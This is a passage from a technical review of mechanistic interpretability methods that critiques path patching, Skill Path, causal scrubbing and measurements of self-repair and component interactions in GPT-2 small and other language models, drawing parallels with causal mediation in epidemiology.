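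They first tested the method against the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, leaving out the Negative Name Movers. It recovered 97.5 percent of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6 percent of its edges. These figures don't count false positives, and lowering the threshold includes more of the whole model as well as more of the known circuit. They then submitted the method to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks methods by how well circuits of various sizes preserve the model's behaviour. The table gives scores from November 2025. Each pair lists the circuits' performance (higher is better), then their distance from the full model (lower is better).

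| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5, indirect object | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Edge patching, counterfactual prompts | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Path effects, removal | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Path effects, counterfactual prompts | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

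With counterfactual prompts, the method nearly matches edge patching on GPT-2 small. On Qwen2.5, it does worse than edge patching on all four scores, and its two performance scores are closer to random. Brunello and colleagues think the search finds too few edges in the larger model, and the computation the search requires grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

The benchmark also doesn't test the paths themselves. It requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths that contain it. In the network with P, Q and R, this sum is 2 for the edge P → Q, the same as the score from patching the edge. The results are therefore little evidence of whether isolating single paths has an advantage.

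### Skill Path

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to remove the interactions between paths by rewriting the network. An MLP receives the sum of the residual stream x and the attention output, so its response doesn't split into one part for each. They add a "compensation" term to make it split:

mlp(attn(x) + x) = mlp(attn(x)) + mlp(x) + Cps(x).

If we also add a term like this for the sum of the heads, each layer of GPT-2 small becomes the sum of 29 parts, including the 12 heads, the MLP's response to the stream, and the MLP's separate response to each head.

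The equation is exact because Cps is defined as whatever the other two terms omit. In the two-component example, (x₃ + x₂)² = x₃² + x₂² + 2x₃x₂, and the compensation term is 2x₃x₂, which equals 2. This separates the interaction from the individual contributions but doesn't remove it. If x₃ changes to 0 and the compensation term keeps its old value, f₁ contributes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, but the real component would output 1. Recomputing the term means that removing one path changes something outside that path. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, an earlier version of the work (2024), always keeps the edges of the compensation terms. The split also covers only one layer at a time. The x that enters a layer is already a sum of earlier outputs, and attention and the MLP apply nonlinear functions to that whole sum.

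After this decomposition, Chen and colleagues run an automated circuit search on small batches of text, and on two altered versions of each text, to see which paths survive. For the induction example "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", where the model should continue with "lesson", one version replaces the final "chinese" with "The" and the other keeps only the final "chinese". A path's "skill effect" is the share of samples in which it survives for the original text but for neither altered version. It doesn't measure how much the path changes the output.

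They applied this to three skills in GPT-2 small: using the previous token, induction, and learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. They checked each skill's paths by removing them and measuring how often the model still produced its original next token. Removing 500 random paths cut this accuracy from 1.00 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Removing the 325 to 622 paths of any one skill cut it to 0.08 or less on every set of texts.

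The paths clearly matter, but the effect of removing them is not specific to one skill, since removing the induction paths also destroys predictions that need only the previous token. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the skills. To support this, the 2024 version reports that removing 129 induction paths absent from the previous-token skill left accuracy on previous-token texts at 0.88, while removing 100 random edges left it at 0.42. The two versions describe different pruning methods but report identical removal results, so it is unclear which method produced them.

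They also report that 74 percent of the edges in the induction paths appear in the previous-token paths, compared with 19 percent for circuits found by the same search without their extra steps. They take this as evidence that induction includes the simpler skill. But inclusion would require most of the previous-token edges to appear in the induction paths, whereas the 74 percent is the share in the other direction.

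### Do path effects add up?

In the network with P, Q and R, the eight path effects sum to the total effect of 8. In the network with f₀ and f₁, they don't:

| Path | Noising this path alone | Denoising this path alone |
|---|---|---|
| x → f₀ → f₁ → output | 3 | 1 |
| x → f₁ → output | 3 | 1 |
| x → f₀ → output | 1 | 1 |
| x → output | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum (total effect: 6)** | **8** | **4** |

Two paths meet at f₁, which squares their sum, so the cross term 2x₃x₂ depends on both. Noising counts it twice, and denoising omits it.

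The effects always add up if the copied network is a sum of separate functions, one for each copy of the input. This holds if every component is affine. A nonlinear component doesn't break this additivity if only one path enters it, as with f₀(x) = x³, but many paths enter a transformer's components. Attention weights depend on products of a head's inputs, and MLPs are nonlinear. The final layer normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, so even paths that share no components can interact there.

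Fixing the attention weights and normalisation scales at their clean values would make a model without MLPs linear, so its path effects would be additive. But those effects would leave out every path's influence on where the heads attend, and the S-Inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit act mainly through that influence.

The scores researchers use can also keep path effects from summing to the total change in the output. With counterfactual prompts, Brunello and colleagues score a path by relative changes in probability, which need not add even when the changes in logits do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ignore the sign of each difference, so two paths whose effects cancel exactly both have positive scores. A skill effect in *Skill Path* is a frequency, so there is no reason to expect skill effects to sum to a change in the output.

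Dividing the paths into just two groups avoids the problem. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen measure the effect of the chosen paths with the others still at a', then the effect of the remaining paths with the chosen ones already at their clean value. The two effects always sum to the total effect. Here they are 1 for x → f₀ → f₁ and 5 for the other three paths together. Switching the paths one at a time also gives contributions that sum to the total effect, but they depend on the order. The path x → f₀ → f₁ contributes 1 if it is switched before x → f₁ and 3 if it is switched after.

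### The graph determines the paths

A researcher could also draw the two-component network with f₀ and its skip connection merged into a single node, A. The network then has two paths, x → A → f₁ → output and x → A → output. Their effects are 4 and 2 under both noising and denoising, and they sum to 6. The function and the prompts are the same as before, but the interaction now takes place inside one path, so it no longer shows up as a discrepancy between paths.

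Both graphs are correct because they compute the same output for every input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several such rewrites, including splitting a layer into heads and splitting the prompt into tokens. The size of the nodes also varies in practice. *APP* (2025) notes that a head's query, key and value activations can be separate nodes, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, goes down to individual neurons.

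The choice of nodes affects what a researcher can claim. Most of the refinements to the induction hypothesis concern which tokens a head draws on, and a graph with one node per head for the whole prompt cannot represent them. Merging nodes can also hide a mechanism. If two heads in a layer push the output by equal amounts in opposite directions, a graph with one node for the layer's attention shows no effect along any path through that node.

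Some researchers use learned features as nodes instead of the model's own components, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) counts both kinds of graph as circuits. A feature is typically a direction in activation space that a separate training procedure finds, and a set of features seldom reproduces an activation exactly. If researchers leave out the part of the activation that the features miss, their graph computes a different function from the model's, and its paths belong to that function. If they give the missing part its own node, the graph is exact, but some of the behaviour may pass through a node they can't interpret. Training a new set of features changes the available paths even if the model's weights don't change, so a claim about a path has to specify the features as well as the model.

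## Causal scrubbing as a test by resampling

Path patching tests which routes through a network matter. Circuit researchers usually also claim to know what the components on those routes compute, for example that a head signals which name has occurred before. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a test for both kinds of claim. The test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should mean the same thing if the researcher's account is right. It makes all such replacements at once and checks whether the model still behaves as before.

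### What a hypothesis contains

The researcher first states the behaviour as the average of some function f over a dataset. Usually f is the model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. A hypothesis about this behaviour then has three parts, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer version of the same work, write as h = (G, I, c):

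- G is a computation graph that gives the same result as the network on every input in the dataset.
- I is an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- c is a correspondence, which pairs each node of I with a different node of G and each edge of I with an edge of G.

Nodes of G with no partner in I are irrelevant under the hypothesis. The correspondence only pairs nodes and doesn't specify how an activation encodes a feature, so causal scrubbing tests whether inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable.

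In Redwood Research's example, the input is three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the network has nodes A, B and C that feed a node D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether z₁ is greater than 3, B represents whether z₂ is greater than 3, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and z₃ are irrelevant.

### The recursive algorithm

The algorithm works backwards from the output. One sample might go as follows.

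1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. D's feature is true for this input. Draw another input for which it is true, say (1, 9, 2). This input now determines what A and B should represent.
3. On (1, 9, 2), A's feature is false and B's is true. Draw a separate input that agrees with each, say (2, 8, 5) for A and (0, 7, 4) for B.
4. Compute A with z₁ = 2, taking the numbers that should not affect it from a random input. Compute B with z₂ = 7 in the same way.
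5. Compute C on an input drawn at random from the whole dataset.
6. Run D and the output on these values of A, B and C, and score the result against the reference input's answer.

In this sample the network never processes the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, D still receives "false" from A and "true" from B, so the prediction should be the same as for (5, 6, 7). Chan and colleagues repeat the procedure many times and compare the average of f with the original model's average.

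When several irrelevant nodes feed the same node, their activations all come from the same randomly chosen input. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as a dozen separate heads.

Each path can carry a different input, so the algorithm in effect copies nodes, as path patching does. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes causal scrubbing as impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths grows exponentially and each needs part of a forward pass.

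### Loss recovered on a bracket checker

Redwood Research reports results as the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss).

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when its predictions are scored against randomly reordered answers. A score of 100 percent means the scrubbed model does as well as the original.

One test used a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Its loss was 0.0003, against 4.30 with shuffled answers. The researchers made three claims about it, numbering layers and heads from zero:

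- **Claim 1.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
- **Claim 2.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first bracket, where head 0.0 has written the overall proportion of opening brackets.
- **Claim 3.** Head 2.1 combines separate checks of the nesting depth at every position.

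| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 without the check on the first bracket | 0.52 | 88% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |

Adding claims 2 and 3 lowers the score because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, so small inaccuracies accumulate.

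The percentages make the hypotheses look better than they should. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87 percent, well above the full hypothesis. The shuffled baseline is very easy to beat because the model is extremely confident, and confident predictions produce a large loss when they are wrong. Randomising the output of head 0.0 that claim 2 depends on lowered the score only from 88 to 84 percent. The differences between hypotheses are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

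A few months later, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He still thinks the method is the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained, and that low scores reflect real gaps in the explanations. For instance, the simple account of induction recovered 35 percent of the loss in a two-layer model, and allowing information to flow along more paths raised this to 86 percent.

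### A joint intervention on many edges

In mediation terms, the simplest case is a hypothesis that one component M is irrelevant and everything else matters. Causal scrubbing then runs the model on an input x and gives M its value from an unrelated input x'. With Y as the output measure, the average change is

E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, M(x'))].

This is an average total indirect effect, except that the baseline is a random input, whereas noising normally uses a matched counterfactual prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this kind of resampling averages the effects of different replacements, which differs from inserting the average activation.

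Testing a realistic hypothesis means intervening jointly on many edges, with replacement values drawn from conditional distributions. A relevant node's replacement comes from inputs on which the node's feature has the same value. An irrelevant node's replacement comes from the whole dataset. If the hypothesis specifies only which paths matter and nothing about features, the method reduces to path patching, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains.

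The score measures whether the behaviour persists under all these replacements together. It doesn't estimate the effect of any one component, and a low score doesn't identify which replacement disrupted the behaviour. A researcher can compare two hypotheses that differ in one place, as in the test of head 0.0. But she makes that comparison with the other replacements in place, so if components interact, the difference may depend on the rest of the hypothesis.

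### Randomised interventional effects

Epidemiologists have a measure that also draws the mediator from a distribution. A natural effect requires the value M(a') for the same person whose outcome is Y(a, m). A randomised interventional effect replaces it with G(a'), a random draw from the values that people with the same measured background would have under a'. The indirect version is

E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))].

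This resembles the total indirect effect, but it needs no cross-world independence, and researchers can identify it even when a recanting witness is present. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, attributes its popularity to these advantages. However, the direct and indirect versions don't generally sum to the ordinary total effect. They sum to the total effect in a population where everyone's mediator is a random draw.

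Miles objects that this effect can be nonzero when nobody has an indirect effect. We can adapt the aspirin example to show how. Suppose the patients fall into two groups of equal size, and the researchers haven't recorded who belongs to which.

| Group | Aspirin if treated | Aspirin if untreated | Recovery, treated or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Never |
| 2 | No | No | Only with aspirin |

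The drug changes aspirin use only in group 1, where aspirin does nothing. In group 2 aspirin would help, but the drug doesn't lead anyone to take it. Every patient's indirect effect is therefore zero. Now suppose we treat everyone and assign aspirin at random, at the rate found among treated patients. Half of all patients get it, and half of those are in group 2, so a quarter of all patients recover. If we instead assign aspirin at the untreated rate, which is zero, nobody recovers. The interventional indirect effect is the difference, 1/4.

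Miles's own counterexample has the same structure but includes a common cause of mediator and outcome that the treatment may affect. Its effect is identifiable and can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such cases in 2017 and called them extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator changes must be entirely different from the people for whom the mediator affects the outcome. Miles answers that ruling this out requires a further assumption. Even with that assumption, the effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect has the same sign.

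He doesn't conclude that the measure is useless. The measure compares two policies, each of which treats everyone and then assigns the mediator by lottery. That comparison can be the right one for someone planning an intervention, but it doesn't establish that the drug works through the mediator. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) repeats the objection and proposes other effects intended to avoid it. It also notes that the false effect would disappear if researchers observed the grouping and accounted for it.

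Neither Redwood Research nor Miles connects this debate to causal scrubbing, so the comparison here is an inference from the definitions. Pairs of prompts take the place of the patients, and a head's activation takes the place of aspirin. In half the pairs, the activation differs between the two prompts, but nothing later responds to it. In the other half, later components would respond to a change, but the activation is the same on both prompts. Patching the activation from one prompt to the other therefore has no effect in any pair. But if we hypothesize that the head is irrelevant and resample its activation across all the clean prompts, the output changes in a quarter of the runs.

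Causal scrubbing would correctly reject the hypothesis that the head is irrelevant, because the output depends on the head having a suitable value for each kind of prompt. But it would be wrong to interpret the damage as an effect that editing the prompt has through the head. If the hypothesis is instead that the activation indicates which half each prompt belongs to, activations are resampled only within each half and the output doesn't change. This corresponds to observing the grouping in the medical example.

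Epidemiologists use random draws because they can't observe the matched value. Causal scrubbing uses them because the hypothesis is that certain activations are interchangeable.

### Shared and separate draws

The result can also depend on whether components share a draw. Suppose s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, M1 = M2 = s, and Y = M1 − M2. The right answer is always 0, and the loss is the squared error, Y².

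| Source of M1 and M2 | Y | Average Y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original input | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One other input for both | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate input for each | 0 half the time, 1 or −1 otherwise | 0 | 1/2 |

M1 and M2 both feed Y directly, so by default they take their values from the same random input, and the hypothesis that neither matters passes. This result is reasonable if the hypothesis means that the network needs no information about s. Using a separate random input for each component tests the stronger claim that M1 and M2 needn't agree, and that claim is false. Researchers should therefore report which components shared a random input.

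The choice of f matters too. If f were Y itself instead of the loss, its average would be 0 in all three cases, so the test would find no difference even with separate draws. The shared draw also hides the components' individual effects. Replacing either M1 or M2 alone changes Y whenever the two inputs have different values of s.

Separate draws can also make a hypothesis look better than it should. If two components add the same random error to the answer, with variance 1, the total error has variance 4. Drawing the components separately reduces this to 2, so the scrubbed model can outperform the original.

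Something similar happened with the bracket checker. In an early version of claim 3, the researchers resampled head 2.1's whole input at each position and recovered 77 percent of the loss. When they split that input into terms and drew them from different strings, the score rose to 84 percent, although the hypothesis had become more specific. Some strings that passed the check at a given position still carried other signs of being unbalanced, and mixing the terms diluted those signs. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because a hypothesis that permits drawing the terms separately also permits drawing them together.

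### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small graphs whose workings were known. In one, the model should add up a list of numbers but always adds 2 too much. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A false hypothesis says that the model ignores this last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

- In half the runs the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.
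- In a quarter of the runs −1 replaces 1, which happens to correct the mistake, and the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss. This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, since a replacement can't improve a perfect answer.

The paper recommends looking at the loss on individual examples. Here the average absolute change in loss is 1, which exposes the problem. A reply posted beneath it defends averages, arguing that a stricter comparison of outputs would also penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise unrelated to why the model performs well. Another suggestion is to choose the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. Always inserting 1 as the last number raises the average error to 3, so this test would reject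 the hypothesis.

Redwood Research describes a related problem with components that lower performance, such as the Negative Name Movers in the indirect-object circuit. A hypothesis that omits these components removes their harmful effect, and the resulting gain can hide the omission of something useful. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add to the hypothesis any detail that changes the score. This remedy is incomplete because the researchers don't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible graphs.

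The dataset also limits the test. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't tell a detector of one from a detector of the other. Even a strong but imperfect correlation can make them hard to distinguish. The first version of claim 1 omitted part of what the heads check but still recovered 88 percent of the loss, and researchers couldn't tell from that number alone what was missing. If a feature is rare, the dataset may contain no second input with the same feature value. Researchers could address this by generating new inputs with the required properties, when they know how.

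A vague hypothesis passes more easily. Under a hypothesis that every node matters and represents everything about its input, the algorithm permits no meaningful replacement and the score is 100 percent. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two ways of computing the same function inside a single node. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a graph that checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, which for positive numbers is the same as checking whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The reply is that researchers can divide the interpretation into smaller steps. A hypothesis that spelled out the stages of one sorting algorithm would fail on a model that used another. The method's developers have also experimented with penalising larger explanations.

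Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the behaviour. Geiger and colleagues' tests of causal abstraction also make replacements that should change the output, and check whether it changes as predicted. In their network that adds three numbers, for example, they insert a different partial sum, whereas causal scrubbing would insert only an equal one and expect the same answer. When a reader suggested adding such tests to causal scrubbing, a Redwood researcher replied that these might put the model in states it never normally reaches, so that even a correct hypothesis could fail. Causal scrubbing already has that risk, since it mixed up to 51 strings in one run of the bracket checker.

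Few researchers have adopted the full algorithm. Shlegeris attributes this partly to the work of implementing it and partly to the low scores it gives people's explanations. The algorithm's way of replacing activations has spread much further. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampled activations a common alternative to averages.

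## Components that back up or depend on one another

Causal scrubbing replaces many activations at once and returns one score for all of them. Patching one component at a time gives each its own score. Those scores may not predict the effect of changing several components together, because one component may compensate for another that is missing, or may be useful only while the other is working.

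### Preemption and overdetermination

In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither throw caused the bottle to shatter. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown.

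Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies both ideas to neural networks. For overdetermination, he imagines two neurons that feed a third, whose activation levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activation is 0 with neither input, 0.95 with one and 0.99 with both. Starting with both inputs, removing either lowers the activation by only 0.04, while removing both lowers it by 0.99, so a search that tests neurons one at a time would probably discard both. The two neurons may detect different things. One might respond to geography and the other to politics, and both would push the model towards country names on a narrow set of prompts. Testing more varied prompts could distinguish them.

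Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, in which an active component suppresses another's contribution. He expects ordinary knockouts to find the active component but miss the backup until the active one is removed. Knockouts find the active component only if the backup compensates incompletely, because full compensation would leave the output unchanged. In GPT-2 small, compensation is nearly complete on the indirect-object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that knocking out all three Name Movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28.

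In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He pointed out that components with similar effects usually each add something measurable, which makes them discoverable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found partial redundancy of this sort. On the greater-than task, knocking out the second MLP of GPT-2 small (MLP1, counting from zero) lowers the score they use by 0.374, and knocking out the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Knocking out both lowers it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. However, this could equally be partial preemption, since MLP1 comes before MLP2 and can influence it. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether MLP2's own output makes up for the loss of MLP1.

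### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found their Backup heads in one small model on one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is its direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The second is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute everything downstream, averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

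They expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, since damage to one layer should also harm later ones. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. After the loss of an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLPs, which normally push the top prediction down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. They were also fairly predictable. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

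A knockout measures zero effect both when a later component cancels what the removed component writes and when a later component replaces it, but the two cases call for different interpretations. Suppose the first component writes x. If the later one always writes the negative of whatever the first writes, the output is 0 with or without the first component, which made no net contribution. If the later one writes x only when the first doesn't, the output is x in both cases, but the first component was responsible for it in the intact model.

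Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from selected prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. In several model families, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens of training data for the Pythia models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

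Many heads in later layers showed self-repair when results were averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair happens without another component taking over. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the other components' contributions to the logits are divided by a smaller number and grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds 1 and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers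 the total by only 0.3.

They say it is unclear what the "true effect" of a component would be if the model perfectly repairs its loss. They also warn that a knockout can put the model in a state no input would produce, so apparent repair may be a side effect of the intervention. They reassure circuit researchers that partial repair rarely hides the most important components, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest, but the Name Movers are an exception.

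Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A knockout compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was already working against the signal. They therefore changed the signal gradually. Four models judged whether factual statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured at each step how much various downstream units contributed to the verdict.

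A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, and then increase its contribution. Most units instead responded roughly linearly to the signal's strength. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal in proportion to its strength. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also opposed the signal in this way. The apparent recruitment of backups would then mostly be a reduction in this opposition as the signal weakens.

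This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the units tested. It is weaker evidence for a general law, because the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and the line holds only between the two natural values of the signal. In their account, normalisation also matters little, explaining at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the two groups measured different quantities.

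Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output during ordinary forward passes in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its Backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads are removed one after another from Pythia-410M, the backup response grows and the heads that suppress copying gradually stop doing so. This suggests that both processes can happen in the same model.

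### The interaction terms in a joint effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact account of how single and joint effects differ. Let Y(C) be the output when one runs the clean prompt and gives every component in the set C its counterfactual value. Y(∅) is then the ordinary clean output. For two components, A and B,

Y(∅) − Y({A, B}) = [Y(∅) − Y({A})] + [Y(∅) − Y({B})] + xINT(A, B),

where the last term is the cross-component interaction,

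xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅).

The two bracketed terms are the components' total indirect effects. The interaction is how much A's effect changes once B is gone, which equals how much B's effect changes once A is gone. In the example with the neuron that levels off, the joint effect of 0.99 is the sum of two individual effects of 0.04 each and an interaction of 0.91.

With more components, there is one interaction term for every subset T of two or more:

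xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R),

where R runs over all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself. The single effects and all these terms add up to the joint effect. To prove this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues collect the coefficient of each Y(R) in the sum. If R is neither empty nor the whole set and leaves out k components, its coefficient is (1 − 1)^k, which is zero. Only Y(∅) and Y(C) remain. Nothing in the proof depends on transformers, so the theorem holds for any system whose parts one can replace. The sizes of the terms are an empirical matter.

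A set of 26 heads has 67,108,837 interaction terms, and checking only the pairs isn't always enough. If three people throw rocks at a bottle together, removing any one or two of them changes nothing. The single effects and pairwise interactions are all zero, and the whole effect appears in the term for the three together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) avoids this problem by running all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the indirect-object circuit. Some heads, including two Name Movers, have little effect when patched alone but contribute substantially in pairs. However, the method relied on a published circuit to choose the ten heads, and each additional head doubles the number of runs.

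xINT and the single-component INT have opposite sign conventions, so their signs are easy to misread. INT is a component's effect with the rest of the model clean minus its effect with the rest counterfactual. xINT is a component's effect after another component is removed minus its effect before. For an AND gate, INT is +1 and xINT is −1, and for an OR gate the signs are reversed. If A and B are the whole system and neither feeds the other, xINT is exactly −INT. In a real network the two can also differ in size, because INT involves changing the entire bypass, while xINT involves changing only the named components.

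### Knocking out the indirect-object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 sentences, each with a matched pABC prompt, to measure the interaction between the 26 heads of the published circuit and the other 118.

| Heads given their counterfactual values | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two effects sum to 6.19, but the joint effect is only 3.68, so xINT is about −2.52 (the last digit differs because of rounding). Knocking out every head does less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, and this also holds individually for 860 of the 1,000 sentences.

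Removing the other heads therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, which means they help the model name the right person. But once the circuit is gone, removing them raises the difference by 1.08, so in that case they favour the wrong name. They are not a reserve for the circuit as a whole, because a reserve would help more when the circuit is missing.

The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap under this replacement method, because faithfulness is measured by noising everything outside the circuit at once. The gap therefore includes every interaction among the 118 excluded heads. Even if each head was excluded because its individual effect was small, their combined effect may not be small.

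Some interactions inside the circuit have the opposite sign. When Gong and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers together with the eight Backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. They also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. For example, suppose Y = s + (1 − s)b, where s is the primary component, b is the backup and both are 1 on the clean prompt. Y equals b when s is 0. But while s is 1, changing b has no effect on Y and the slope of Y with respect to b is zero, so these measurements can't distinguish b from a component that never affects Y.

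They also prove that when a set is removed, the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all interaction terms linking the head to members of that set. Researchers can therefore get the total from one comparison instead of millions of separate runs, and Gong and colleagues base a search method on this. Interactions can still go undetected if their terms cancel in the total.

### Two kinds of backup head

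The eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled Backup Name Movers don't all behave like backups. The table uses measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The last column is the sum of each head's ordinary total effect and its cross-interaction with the three Name Movers.

| Head | INT | Total effect, Name Movers intact | Total effect, Name Movers knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
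| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L9H7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| L11H9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Heads L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 copy names much as the Name Movers do, but each has about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working. Heads L10H2, L10H6, L11H9 and L11H2 become more helpful when the Name Movers are knocked out. INT doesn't separate the two groups.

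The architecture explains part of this. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as two of the Name Movers and one layer before the third, so they can't read any Name Mover's output, and the knockout doesn't change their own outputs. They could still be on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, without requiring that it had grown.

Interactions can cancel. For example, L10H10's effect grows by 0.050 when only the Name Mover L9H9 is missing, but shrinks by 0.015 when all three Name Movers are.

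A positive xINT doesn't always indicate a backup, either. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Negative Name Mover have positive interactions, because the Negative Name Movers do less harm when the S-Inhibition heads are missing. Removing L8H6, for example, changes the effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62. The S-Inhibition heads have negative interactions with all nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. These pairs work in series, so removing one head reduces the effect of the other. The strongest such interaction, −0.503, is between L8H6 and the Induction head L5H5.

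### Twenty-four ways to divide a total effect

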